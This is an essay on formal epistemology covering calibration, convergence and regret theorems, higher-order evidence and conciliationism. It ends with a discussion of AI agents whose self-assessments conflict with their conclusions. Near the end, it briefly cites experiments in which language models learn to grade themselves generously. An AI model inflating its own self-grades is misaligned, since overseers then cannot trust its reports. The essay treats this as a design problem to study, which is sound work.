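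In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism and uses it to answer a common worry, which arises when people realise that they would have different beliefs if they had grown up in another community or gone to another school. Schoenfield replies that a person can regard her own standards for weighing evidence as more likely to lead to the truth than other permissible ones, and so has a reason to keep the beliefs those standards support. In *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, Simpson (2017) argues that appealing to standards does not solve the problem. One difficulty is that the person's school may have given her the standards as well as the beliefs.

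If it did, the person seems forced to conclude that she was lucky in her schooling. Skipper, in *Can Arbitrary Beliefs Be Rational?*, shows that three attractive claims conflict here:

- Beliefs can be rational even if the believer thinks that factors unrelated to the truth helped to produce them.
- A rational agent expects its own beliefs to be more accurate than any specific alternative.
- It is irrational to credit oneself with this kind of luck.

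An example of Roger White's makes the third claim plausible. Someone has two pills, one of which will give him a true belief about some question and the other a false one. He swallows one at random, finds himself with a belief and reasons that, since the belief is true, he must have taken the right pill. If he did this ten times, he would have to think he had beaten odds of about a thousand to one.

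The inspectors' position is less absurd on any single question, where each expects to beat the other by only 0.0225 on the Brier score. But over a thousand unrelated batches, with four faulty components in a sample of five from each, each inspector is practically certain that her own predictions will have the better total score. They can't both be right. If a coin toss had decided which of them learned to use λ = 1 and which λ = 10, each would have to think that the coin landed in her favour. Two neural networks could be in a similar position if they learned from the same data but started with different random weights.

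Adam Elga accepted that a rational agent may have to consider itself lucky to have reliable standards. In Skipper's version of his argument, God throws a die to decide whether to give someone reliable standards, and tells her about the throw but not the result. If she became less confident in her standards, those same standards would have to recommend doubting themselves. Elga thought this conflicted with immodesty, and concluded that she should remain confident in them. Joshua Schechter objected that this makes an agent's most basic standards immune to criticism.

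Elga seems to overstate what immodesty requires. An updating rule covers every piece of evidence, including news about the die. Suppose the person thinks that claims to which she gives credence 0.9 are true 90% of the time if her standards are reliable, and 50% of the time if they aren't. On hearing about the die, she could lower her credence in such a claim to 0.7, halfway between the two. She would then expect 0.7 to have a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 she would expect from her old 0.9. She has lost confidence in her earlier judgement, but her rule is still immodest in Lewis's sense.

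This does not remove all the luck, since the figures of 90% and 50% also come from her standards. Skipper considers another way out, based on a suggestion of Schoenfield's, in which people who learn that chance shaped their beliefs retreat to a range of credences. Ranges are not strictly immodest, so these people could then settle on one precise credence without expecting to lose accuracy. But Skipper points out that once they have settled on it, they will expect it to be more accurate than the others in the range, and will have to call the choice lucky. He is inclined to deny that beliefs formed in this way can be rational, but he thinks anyone who denies it must explain where the opposing arguments go wrong. One such argument is that the denial leads to scepticism if nobody can justify their most basic standards without using them.

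The inspectors can at least compare their total scores over the thousand batches. The one with the worse total will have seen a result she thought practically impossible. Whether she learns from it depends on her prior. If she is certain that the batches are independent, she will attribute the result to chance and use the same λ on the next batch.

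## Convergence and regret guarantees for updating rules

An agent that is certain of the wrong things can dismiss a long run of bad predictions as chance. Some statistical theorems seem to show that enough evidence would eventually correct any sensible updating rule, but many of them rely on the agent's prior, as the comparisons of expected accuracy do. Other theorems, called regret bounds, hold for any data but guarantee less.

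### Dawid's theorem on calibration

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every day and learns the next day whether it rained. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that any coherent forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, meaning, for example, that it will rain on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

The theorem also covers days selected in other ways, provided that the selector decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. This matters because ordinary calibration is easy to achieve. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who follows the overall frequency will settle at 0.5 and be calibrated. But it never rains on the day after a wet day, and her average forecast for those days is still about 0.5. For any selection of this kind that includes infinitely many days, Dawid's forecaster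 has credence 1 that the gap between the proportion of wet days and her average forecast on the selected days will shrink to zero.

The proof uses the martingale property. Her error on a given day is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, minus her forecast. By her own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever has happened before, since otherwise she would have announced a different forecast. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 after 10,000 days.

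Every probability in this proof is the forecaster's own. Suppose she also states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures turn out higher than her median. Under her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. But she still has credence 0.5 that tomorrow's temperature will exceed her median for tomorrow, because she chose that median after seeing the whole record. Dawid points out that if she now adjusts her forecasts to correct for the record, she is incoherent.

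Dawid found this troubling, since real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and a reasonable one would accept that she might not be. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, replied that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be proved wrong. Kadane added that the theorem assumes the forecaster has already decided how she would respond to every future discovery, including new theories of the weather, which no person could do. A program with fixed weights does have a response to every possible input, but those responses may not be coherent.

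Dawid thought the problem would be harmless for "a constructed statistical system", such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a system tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. He recommended that forecasters treat their own credences the same way, but admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve their calibration. The approach works for the diagnostic program because its users can question its reliability, which the program itself cannot do. It would not help a program that had to decide on its own whether it was still working.

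In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) settled an open question by proving that no coherent forecaster can learn from her record so well that she would be calibrated whatever happened. For example, if it rained on exactly those days when her forecast was below 0.5, the frequency of rain on those days would be 100%, far above her forecasts.

### Belot's objection

Other theorems concern convergence to the truth. Suppose an agent is trying to learn the bias of a coin, and its prior gives some credence to every range of biases, however narrow. As the agent sees more tosses, its credence will almost certainly concentrate around the true bias. "Almost certainly" refers to the coin's actual chances, so the result does not depend on the agent's opinion of itself. It does assume that the coin's bias is fixed and the tosses are independent. The result does not apply to an agent certain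 that its test has a false-alarm rate of 10%, since its prior excludes every other rate.

A more general theorem shows that the agent is certain its credence in any hypothesis about an endless stream of data will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that this certainty is a defect ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

Suppose a machine passes or fails a check every day, and an agent wants to know whether the failures will ever stop for good. The agent has credence 0.5 that the results will be like fair coin tosses forever. It gives the other 0.5 to the results being like fair coin tosses for some finite number of days, after which the machine always passes. Half of that second 0.5 goes to zero days, a quarter to one day, an eighth to two days, and so on.

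If the machine fails on day 10, the agent's credence that the failures will stop drops to about 0.001. Eleven passes in a row raise it to 0.57. If the machine then fails on day 22, the credence drops below one in four million, and another 23 passes bring it back to 0.57. If the failures continue on this pattern (days 10, 22, 46, 94 and so on), the agent will repeatedly come to think that they have probably stopped, though they never do.

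Before it sees any data, the agent gives credence 0 to an endless series of these increasingly long runs of passes, because their chances shrink so fast. If the results are like coin tosses, the chance that 11 passes follow a failure on day 10 is 1 in 2,048, and the chance that 23 follow a failure on day 22 is about 1 in 8 million.

Yet in one mathematical sense, streams that defeat the agent are typical. The sense comes from a game in which two players build a stream by taking turns to add a finite block of results. Topologists call a property typical if the second player can always ensure that the finished stream has it. Here the second player only has to add, at each turn, a long run of passes followed by a failure. Belot proves that such streams are typical for any open-minded agent, meaning one that further data could always lead to change its opinion on such a question. Agents that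 are not open-minded in this sense also fail on infinitely many streams.

Belot objects that the agent must be certain of success. He does not blame it for failing, because every method of answering such questions fails on many streams. Someone choosing a prior for this problem might reasonably think that it suits the problem well but has some chance of failing, yet no prior of the usual kind allows both opinions.

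### What the replies concede

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject topological typicality as a guide to modesty. At every turn of the game just described, the second player could add an enormous run of passes and then an even longer run of failures, so it is topologically typical for the proportion of failures to swing forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. An agent that gave every typical property credence 1 would be certain of these swings whatever data it saw, which seems immodest. They propose judging modesty by whether shared evidence can resolve disagreements between investigators. They also concede that coherence is not enough to make credences reasonable, since someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon can be coherent.

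*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019) replies that Belot does not hold the strong principles that Cisewski and colleagues attribute to him. His objection concerns what an agent is permitted to think. One can agree that agents need not expect failure on typical streams and still find it odd that they are not permitted to give it any credence.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers this by giving up *countable additivity*, the axiom that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, an agent's credences about every finite stretch of data no longer determine its credences about the whole infinite stream, so the agent can give some credence to the possibility that it will never converge to the truth. This reply is unavailable to anyone who regards countable additivity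 as a requirement of rationality. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong et al., 2020) also shows that the humble priors proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can lead an agent to become ever more certain of a falsehood.

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against agents with precise credences and recommends imprecise ones. In the machine example, a second prior could give some credence to the stream with failures on days 10, 22, 46 and so on. An agent whose imprecise credences included both priors would not be certain that the first would succeed.

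Simon Huttegger's 2015 reply keeps precise credences and the usual axioms. He grants that we should be careful in interpreting certainty about the infinite long run, but argues that Belot's worries largely disappear if we take the theorem to describe what happens after a large but finite number of observations. The agent watching the machine can calculate that long misleading runs after the first few weeks are extremely unlikely, but it calculates this from the same prior.

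The objection also applies to only some questions. According to *Pride and Probability*, success is topologically typical for several classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not. These replies concern how confident an agent may be that it will succeed, and they do not guarantee success on the streams its prior rules out.

### A bound that holds on every stream

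A different kind of theorem compares an agent with a list of rival rules on whatever data arrive. Suppose N rules forecast the same data, and an agent uses a weighted average of their forecasts. Each rule starts with a weight of 1/N. After each outcome, the agent multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that the rule gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is conditionalisation applied to the question of which rule to follow, and statisticians call the result a *Bayesian mixture*.

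On the logarithmic score, a rule's penalties for the separate outcomes add up to −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The mixture's probability for that sequence is the average of the N rules' probabilities, so

mixture's total = −ln[(P₁ + … + P_N)/N] ≤ −ln[P_best/N] = best rule's total + ln N

The inequality holds because dropping the other rules' terms can only make the sum smaller. The proof requires no assumptions about how the data arise, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most ln N, even if an opponent chooses every outcome. The difference between these two losses is called *regret*.

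In one model of the component test, 10% of sound components test positive, and in another, 50% do. After a positive result, the credence in a fault is 0.774 under the first model and 0.407 under the second. A mixture that starts with equal weights on the two models has a credence of 0.59. If somebody then takes the component apart and finds it sound, the weights become 0.28 and 0.72, because the models had assigned that outcome probabilities of 0.226 and 0.593. After the next positive result, the mixture's credence in a fault is 0.51.

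The mixture's total loss is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the better model's, however many components there are. If the false-alarm rate is really 50%, an agent certain that it is 10% can expect to lose about 191 more than the correct model over 1,000 components, while the mixture loses at most 0.69 more.

The equal starting weights are still a prior, but the bound does not depend heavily on them. A rule with starting weight w can beat the mixture by at most ln(1/w), which is 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. An agent can therefore include many rules it thinks are probably wrong without losing much accuracy, but it cannot recover if it gives the right rule zero weight.

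The bound compares the mixture only with rules on the list, so it guarantees little if they are all poor. If the two models had false-alarm rates of 10% and 15% when the true rate was 50%, the mixture would approach the second model's average score of 0.68 per component, which is worse than the 0.61 from ignoring the test. If "ignore the test" were added to the list, the mixture's total score would be worse than that rule's by at most ln 3, or 1.10.

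A mixture can also do badly for a long time without violating the bound. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% for the first 1,000 components and then rises to 50%. By then, the mixture gives nearly all its weight to the first model, and the second model's weight will take roughly another 500 components to catch up. During that time, the mixture does worse than a rule that ignores the test. It still satisfies the bound, because the bound compares it with each model over the whole stream. The agent could have protected itself by including rules that follow the first model up to some component and the second from then on. With 2,000 of these rules, one for each possible changeover, the mixture's total loss would exceed that of the best rule by at most ln 2,000, or 7.6.

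The bound covers only forecasts the agent can score, so the agent must also learn the outcomes. If nobody takes apart the components that test positive, the agent cannot score its forecasts for them. The bound also concerns only predictions of the next outcome. In Belot's example, a mixture could predict each day's check almost as well as the best rule on its list without ever settling whether the failures will stop.

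### Schurz's defence of induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses bounds of this kind to defend induction. He describes a *meta-inductivist*, who tracks the predictions of every method available to her and gives more weight to the methods that have done well. These might include ordinary induction, counter-induction and crystal-gazing. Schurz draws on theorems from machine learning that cover other measures of success as well as the logarithmic score. Whatever the world is like, the meta-inductivist's long-run average score is at least as good as that of the best method in a finite pool.

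His argument has two steps. The theorem shows, without assuming that the future will resemble the past, that meta-induction is the best available policy for choosing among methods. Experience then shows that ordinary induction has predicted better than its rivals so far, so the meta-inductivist has reason to rely on it. If the crystal-gazer started to predict better, the meta-inductivist would gradually shift weight to him.

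This breaks the symmetry in Salmon's parallel argument, in which the counter-inductive rule supports itself as well as the inductive rule does. No comparable theorem holds for the opposite policy of favouring whichever method has failed most often. If 80% of components keep turning out faulty, that policy will select the counter-inductive rule, and its average Brier score will approach 0.52 when 0.16 was available.

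Tom Sterkenburg concluded in 2020 that the argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction, but with important qualifications. It has to assume that there is a single inductive method and that this method has been clearly more successful than the alternatives. It also supports keeping to induction only for now, since the method with the best record may do badly from tomorrow. Sterkenburg thinks the argument also needs a stronger notion of optimality to deal with a further problem posed by the pool of rival methods.

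The qualification about time seems right and applies equally to an agent that relies on a mixture. The agent can know in advance that it will not do much worse overall than the best rule on its list, but not that this rule will predict the next component well.

### Reliability and the agent's own view

Reliabilists evaluate a rule by how accurate it actually tends to be. Two factories might use identical inspection agents, both of which believe that 10% of sound components test positive. The true rate is 10% in the first factory and 50% in the second. Both agents expect the same accuracy from their rule and can give the same reasons for using it, but a reliabilist would call only the first agent's rule reliable.

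Some philosophers find this harsh on the second agent, which reasoned just as well from what it believed. Beddor mentions the reply that its credences are unjustified but excusable. For people deciding whether to use the agent's estimates, this dispute matters less than the difference in accuracy, which they can measure by taking components apart. An agent might do well on 20 components by luck, so its record is only evidence of reliability, which also covers similar situations that have not arisen.

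Beddor also has to say how reliable an updating process must be. He suggests that a justified credence must come from the most reliable process the agent is able to use. A shortcut could therefore qualify for an agent that finds exact conditionalisation too difficult. This is a sensible way to assess whether an agent is doing its best, but its best may still be too inaccurate for the job. A credence that is justified in Beddor's sense may therefore need checking before anyone scraps a component because of it.

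It is also less clear than it sounds which rules the agent is able to use. At a minimum, Beddor requires that a process give the same credences whenever the agent learns the same thing. The better rule in the second factory, with credences of 0.407 and 0.146, meets this condition, but the agent there would reject it if offered it.

An agent can apply the Bayesian standard of expected accuracy using only its own credences, but it needs information about its environment to apply the reliabilist standard. A mixture lets it use this information as it arrives. If the agent in the second factory had started with equal weight on the two models, it would typically have needed to take apart about two dozen components to give the correct model a weight of 99%. It could then expect that model to remain the better one as long as the components and the test stayed the same. If it had started with zero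 weight on the correct model, that weight would have stayed at zero however many components it took apart.

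## Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

An agent that takes components apart learns about its test, but it can also receive evidence about itself, such as a log of the times it misapplied its own procedure. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning *higher-order evidence*. The theorems on convergence and regret do not cover it, because they assume that the agent applies its rule without error.

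### The hypoxic pilot

The standard example involves hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that makes people reason badly while feeling clear-headed. Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* describes a pilot who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. The readings support this conclusion, and her reasoning is sound. She then hears that she is probably hypoxic.

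It seems that she should become much less confident. Suppose she knows that hypoxic pilots get such calculations right only one time in six. If every pilot who received this warning kept a credence of 0.95 in her own answer, their average Brier score would be 0.75. If they all dropped to 1/6, it would improve to 0.14. This pilot's answer is right, so she would score better by staying at 0.95, but she can't tell that she is among the sixth who are right. The pilots who went wrong feel just as clear-headed, and if she repeats the calculation, she will be using the same oxygen-starved brain.

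A warning that a pilot is hypoxic is unusual evidence about the pilot's fuel calculation because it has no bearing on the fuel. A colleague on the ground who does the same calculation from the same readings learns nothing about the fuel from the warning. Doubting the conclusion because of the warning also conflicts with coherence. The conclusion follows from the readings by arithmetic, so a coherent agent that is certain of the readings must be certain of the conclusion. Christensen accepts that an agent who responds well to higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of its own reasoning, will sometimes be confident of the premises of a valid argument and doubt its conclusion.

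### Which attitude should give way

Suppose the pilot accepts the warning and judges that she is not justified in believing she has enough fuel, but believes it anyway. Holding a belief while judging that one is not justified in holding it is called *epistemic akrasia*. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) distinguishes three positions on such cases.

On *defeat views*, the warning removes the justification that the readings gave her, so she should give up the belief. If she kept that justification, she could argue that she has enough fuel, so her calculation gave the right answer and the warning was misleading. Anyone could dismiss any warning this way, by appealing to the conclusion it calls into question. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* rules this out by requiring people to assess a challenge independently of the reasoning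 it challenges.

Titelbaum defends the *right-reasons view*, on which nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. It implies that the pilot, whose reasoning was sound, should keep her belief and give up the judgement that it is unjustified. The advice is different for pilots who calculated incorrectly, and neither group can tell which advice applies to them.

On *level-splitting views*, she can keep both attitudes, because the readings justify her belief about the fuel and the warning justifies her belief about her reasoning. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio defends a view of this kind but still criticises people who ignore credible warnings. Even if a particular belief remains justified, such people tend to keep their beliefs whatever the warnings indicate, and the warnings are usually right.

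Christensen describes a case in which akrasia is hard to avoid, although it sounds absurd in the pilot's case. Chen has strong evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people answer logic problems wrongly 90% of the time. She looks at an argument that is in fact invalid. An ideally rational person in her position would see that it is invalid, allow for the drug and become confident that it is *valid*. Suppose Chen does this and knows that a rational person would reason this way. She now believes that the argument is valid, but she knows that a rational person looking at a valid argument, with the same evidence about the drug, would become confident that it was invalid. She therefore has to conclude that her own high credence in "valid" is irrational.

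Chen can still sensibly keep that credence, because she expects it to be accurate. Akrasia is usually a mistake because irrational beliefs are usually more likely to be false, but Chen has reason to think that this connection fails in her case. It fails in the same way in the puzzle of the unmarked clock, where the evidence supported a high credence in "odd" exactly when the position was even.

### Views that cast doubt on themselves

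Christensen uses the name *Modest Believing* for the principle that rational confidence should reflect evidence of one's own fallibility. (This modesty concerns a person's abilities and is compatible with immodesty in Lewis's sense.) Many able philosophers reject Modest Believing, so someone who follows it can't be very confident that it is true.

Alma, another of Christensen's characters, illustrates the difficulty. She has credence 0.9 in physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. She also accepts *conciliationism*, the view that people should move towards the opinions of equally able people who disagree with them. After talking to Bento, an equally able philosopher who rejects physicalism, she lowers her credence in it to 0.5. Bento then tells her that he also rejects conciliationism and thinks people should stick to their own judgement of the arguments, so she lowers her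 credence in conciliationism to 0.5. The rational credence for her in physicalism is 0.5 if conciliationism is true and 0.9 if Bento is right about disagreement. Her estimate of the rational credence is therefore the average, 0.7. If her credence must match that estimate, conciliationism seems to require both 0.5 and 0.7.

The calculation is stranger still when the disputed claim is conciliationism itself. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, discusses a solution by Matt Weiner, in which someone certain of conciliationism meets an equally able person certain that it is false. Conciliationism recommends a credence of 0.5 in conciliationism, and the opposing view recommends staying at 1. If she weights these recommendations by her own credence x in conciliationism, then

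x = 0.5x + 1(1 − x)

which gives x = 2/3. This answer is stable, but Christensen doubts that the reasoning behind it makes sense. The more probable she thinks conciliationism is, the more weight she gives to the recommendation to doubt it.

### Elga's exemption

Elga generalizes this difficulty in "How to Disagree about How to Disagree" (in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement*, 2010), adapting Lewis's comparison with consumer magazines. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells readers to buy only toaster X but also to follow *Smart Shopper*, which recommends only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. An updating rule has the same fault if it prescribes certain credences in response to some evidence and also tells the agent to adopt a rival rule that prescribes different ones. Elga argues that conciliationism does this whenever a respected adviser rejects it, and concludes that its unrestricted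 form "stands refuted".

Elga's remedy is to conciliate about most subjects but not about the right response to disagreement. He argues that this exemption is not arbitrary, though it looks like special pleading, because every fundamental rule has to treat itself this way. He imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* tests toasters rigorously but ranks itself first among ratings magazines every year. The editors can reply that they offer their recommendations as good ones, and can't consistently do that while rating contrary recommendations higher.

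Christensen grants that the exemption has a general justification but still finds it unsatisfactory. People come to accept the restricted view by working through difficult philosophical arguments, as they do with physicalism. If someone remains certain of the view while better philosophers reject it, she must think either that she reasons unusually well on this one topic or that she was lucky. She has no good grounds for either belief, and the reason for conciliating was to avoid such flattering explanations. A rival view could also exempt itself, and its supporters could then be just as certain.

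The argument also counts against principles that almost nobody would give up. Christensen gives the example of someone who thinks about a hard question for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them cleverer, have thought about it for much longer and independently reached the opposite answer. Surely she should become less confident in her answer. But if the question is whether the principle behind that advice is true, and she had answered yes, following the principle would make her less confident in it.

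A complete updating rule assigns one set of credences to each body of evidence, including evidence that experts reject the rule. It can assign Alma 0.5 in physicalism and 0.5 in conciliationism without assigning two credences to the same claim. As Christensen points out, the contradiction arises only if an agent who doubts a rule should rely on it less in setting her other credences. Otherwise, Alma can keep following a rule that she thinks may well be mistaken. She may then be akratic, so the objection succeeds only if akrasia of this kind is irrational.

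### Whether immodesty can rescue a modest agent

One way to defend such akrasia is to appeal to Lewis's kind of immodesty. Christensen defended akrasia by appeal to accuracy in earlier work, but he argues in his 2026 paper that this appeal cannot work in general.

He begins with the philosophy student described earlier, whom he calls Modini. Her question is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a good predictor has filled them according to the choice it expected. The arguments alone make her 0.95 confident that she should take both boxes. When she learns that just over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and more than 20% disagree, her confidence drops to 0.75. Some older students then persuade her of *Authentic Believing*, the theory that rational people rely on their own judgement and ignore evidence of their fallibility. By that standard, the rational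 confidence is 0.95, but she stays at 0.75.

She seems to have a good reason to keep her credence of 0.75 instead of adopting 0.95, the credence she considers rational. Given her current credence, 0.75 has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 and 0.95 has one of 0.2275, and lower scores are better. She cares more about being accurate than about being rational, so expecting her current credence to be more accurate supports her modesty about her own abilities.

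Christensen then describes Armod, who is in the same position except that the older students have also convinced him that straight distance is the correct measure of inaccuracy. This measure is not strictly proper, since it rewards moving towards certainty without new evidence. By Armod's lights, his credence of 0.75 has an expected inaccuracy of

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

while 0.95 has

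0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275

He now expects the "authentic" credence to be more accurate as well as more rational, so he can't defend 0.75 as Modini did. But he has done nothing wrong. A principle that requires people to defer to experts about Newcomb's problem should also require them to defer to experts about how to measure accuracy. Keeping a credence of 0.6 in the earlier coin example isn't irrational either, although straight distance favours certainty there too.

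Armod might also have no views about accuracy. He might never have heard of the Brier score, or might agree with Scott Sturgeon, who argues that most credences can't be accurate or inaccurate. Christensen concludes that rational belief does not depend on such views. Someone who has seen a die land on two in a sixth of many rolls should have credence 1/6 in a two on the next roll, whether or not she has any opinion about that credence's accuracy. If she uses the Brier score, she will expect 1/6 to be the most accurate credence *because* it is the credence she has.

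The same is true of higher-order evidence. The pilot needs to know only that hypoxic people are often confident of wrong answers. She has evidence that her thinking was of a kind that often leads to false conclusions, so she should lose confidence even if she has no concept of a rational belief, or if she accepts Authentic Believing and thinks her original confidence was perfectly rational. The news that his credence is not "authentic" gives Armod no such evidence, and Christensen compares it to learning that the die is red.

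A defender of accuracy arguments could reply that Armod is wrong about how to measure accuracy. Theorists can assess his credences by the Brier score even if he would not, and Christensen allows for this. But this reply doesn't justify Armod's credences from his own point of view. Gibbard's argument about bets justifies them more easily, since Armod would expect to make less money if he bet as though his credence were 0.95. This gives him a reason to stay at 0.75 whatever he thinks accuracy is, although on Christensen's view he doesn't need it.

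### An AI agent that keeps conclusions it judges unjustified

A negative verdict on an agent's own belief therefore matters to the extent that it is evidence of an error. Even when it is, the belief may have been formed using better information than the verdict was. Agolli argues that this could happen in AI agents built to correct their own work.

In Agolli's example, an agent correctly reasons from a software library's source code that an attacker could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not identify an error in it. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, its *self-assessment*, accepts the warning. Designers might give the agent a *veto*, a rule that withdraws any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

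The best defence of the veto resembles Lasonen-Aarnio's criticism of people who ignore warnings. If an agent can't distinguish accurate warnings from misleading ones, and most warnings are accurate, it will do better by deferring to all of them. To tell them apart, it would have to be sensitive to errors it had failed to notice. Agolli replies that an AI agent might have this sensitivity through an internal signal that influences which conclusions it keeps but is unavailable to the process that assesses them.

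Suppose 1,000 conclusions have drawn warnings. Of these, 900 are ill-founded, meaning that the agent reached them by defective reasoning, and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores 1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. The signal is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. The self-assessment cannot use this signal, but it has a cue of its own, such as the result of a fallible check. Agolli divides the conclusions as follows:

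| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The possible policies then have these scores:

| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
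| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Follow the signal, but let the self-assessment veto | 38 | 1 | +37 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, since it approves 40 well-founded ones and rejects 880 ill-founded ones. But the veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of these. Its errors are concentrated there because the agent keeps conclusions only when the signal is present, which is mostly when the agent's reasoning was sound.

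The self-assessment is right 920 times, only 20 more than if it rejected everything. The signal, used alone, is right 950 times. Whichever of two yes-or-no judges is right more often overall is also right more often when they disagree. Here the signal and the self-assessment disagree 122 times, and the signal is right in 76 of those cases. A designer who knew both totals, rather than just the self-assessment's, would therefore have some reason to doubt the veto.

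The result also depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost more than about 1.3 times what keeping a well-founded one gained, the veto would improve the score. If it lost more than about 2.1 times as much, even following the signal would be worse than dropping every conclusion. In security work, either error could be worse, since a false report may waste a day and a missed vulnerability may let in an attacker.

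Lasonen-Aarnio might object that an agent that overrides its own judgement has a bad disposition, even if it does well in this case. Her criticism of akrasia assumes that the akratic person would ignore good and bad judgements alike. Agolli answers that this agent distinguishes between them, since among the conclusions its self-assessment rejects, it keeps 95% of the well-founded ones and only 5% of the ill-founded ones.

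### Why agreement is a poor training target

Designers might instead reward the agent in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, and let training determine which changes. Agolli objects that the same conflict can call for opposite corrections. For example, an auditing agent might conclude that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in that ledger are not unique, so the agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment, but it continues to hold the conclusion anyway. This agent should give up its conclusion, whereas the agent inspecting the software library should keep its conclusion and needs better information for its self-assessment.

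Agolli constructs two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions to show that the conflict alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. In both groups, 100 conclusions are well-founded, the agent keeps 140, and the self-assessment rejects all 1,000. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 95 are well-founded in the first group and 45 in the second. A veto lowers the score from 50 to 0 in the first group and raises it from −50 to 0 in the second. Making the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, which Agolli calls an *echo*, raises the number of correct assessments from 900 to 950 in the first group and lowers it from 900 to 850 in the second. A training objective that measures only agreement would reward both changes equally in both groups.

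Rewarding agreement can also destroy information. If the self-assessment always repeats the agent's decision, it provides no further evidence about which conclusions are sound. In the earlier example, among the conclusions the agent keeps, only 1 of the 39 that its self-assessment approves is ill-founded, compared with 44 of the 101 that it rejects. Disagreement may even become more frequent as an agent improves, if its self-assessment starts to detect errors it used to miss. Agolli cites experiments in which language models drop correct answers or learn to grade themselves generously, though none of these experiments trained a model specifically to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree.

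### Checking instead of withdrawing

Agolli proposes that an agent that judges its own reasoning to be faulty should investigate the conclusion, not automatically reject it. The agent should reject a conclusion because of such a judgment only if there is evidence that doing so helps it distinguish sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

In the example, the agent's self-assessment is a good guide to which conclusions it should check, even though it is a poor guide to which it should drop. Suppose the agent must also decide which of its 140 kept conclusions to report to other investigators, with the same scores as before. Reporting all of them unchecked earns 50 points. For 0.2 points each, the agent can have a conclusion checked and withhold it if it turns out to be ill-founded. If it checks only the 101 that fail its self-assessment, it earns 57 − 20.2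 = 36.8 from those and 37 from the others, a total of 73.8. Checking all 140 would earn 67.

The investigation has to examine the disputed inference, since repeating the original method would probably repeat any error. Agolli also recommends giving the self-assessment access to the signal, or to a record of how often the conclusions the agent keeps prove well-founded. This would not repeat Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge if somebody had compared those conclusions with the facts. The self-assessment should also keep its own checks, so it can still reach a different result. While a dispute is unresolved, the agent may need to mark its finding as contested or postpone an irreversible action, even if it is right to keep the belief.

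The argument about design does not depend on whether such an agent has beliefs, because two components that disagree present the same problem either way. One might doubt that it has them, since a language model could call a function exploitable in reply to one prompt and call the same analysis inadequate in reply to another. Agolli agrees that this alone would not be akrasia. The agent would have to use the conclusion as a premise in its later reasoning, while its judgement that the analysis was inadequate governed how it reported the conclusion and whether it asked for verification.

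A more serious limitation is that the example shows only what is possible, since Agolli chose the frequencies, the weights and the penalty for checking. Experiments have found signals inside language models that help predict whether an answer is *correct*, but no study has measured one that tracks whether the reasoning was *sound*. A signal of correctness would favour true conclusions even when the agent reached them by bad reasoning. Nor has anyone shown that a signal of soundness guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning but is unavailable to the model when it assesses itself.

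Agolli suggests testing an agent on investigations whose soundness the experimenters already know, including some that reached true conclusions through bad reasoning and others that reached false conclusions through sound reasoning about misleading inputs. The experimenters could then strengthen or weaken the signal directly. In an agent of the kind Agolli describes, this would change which conclusions the agent keeps but not its self-assessment. Changing the evaluator's record would change the self-assessment, but the agent would still keep its conclusions wherever the signal was strong.

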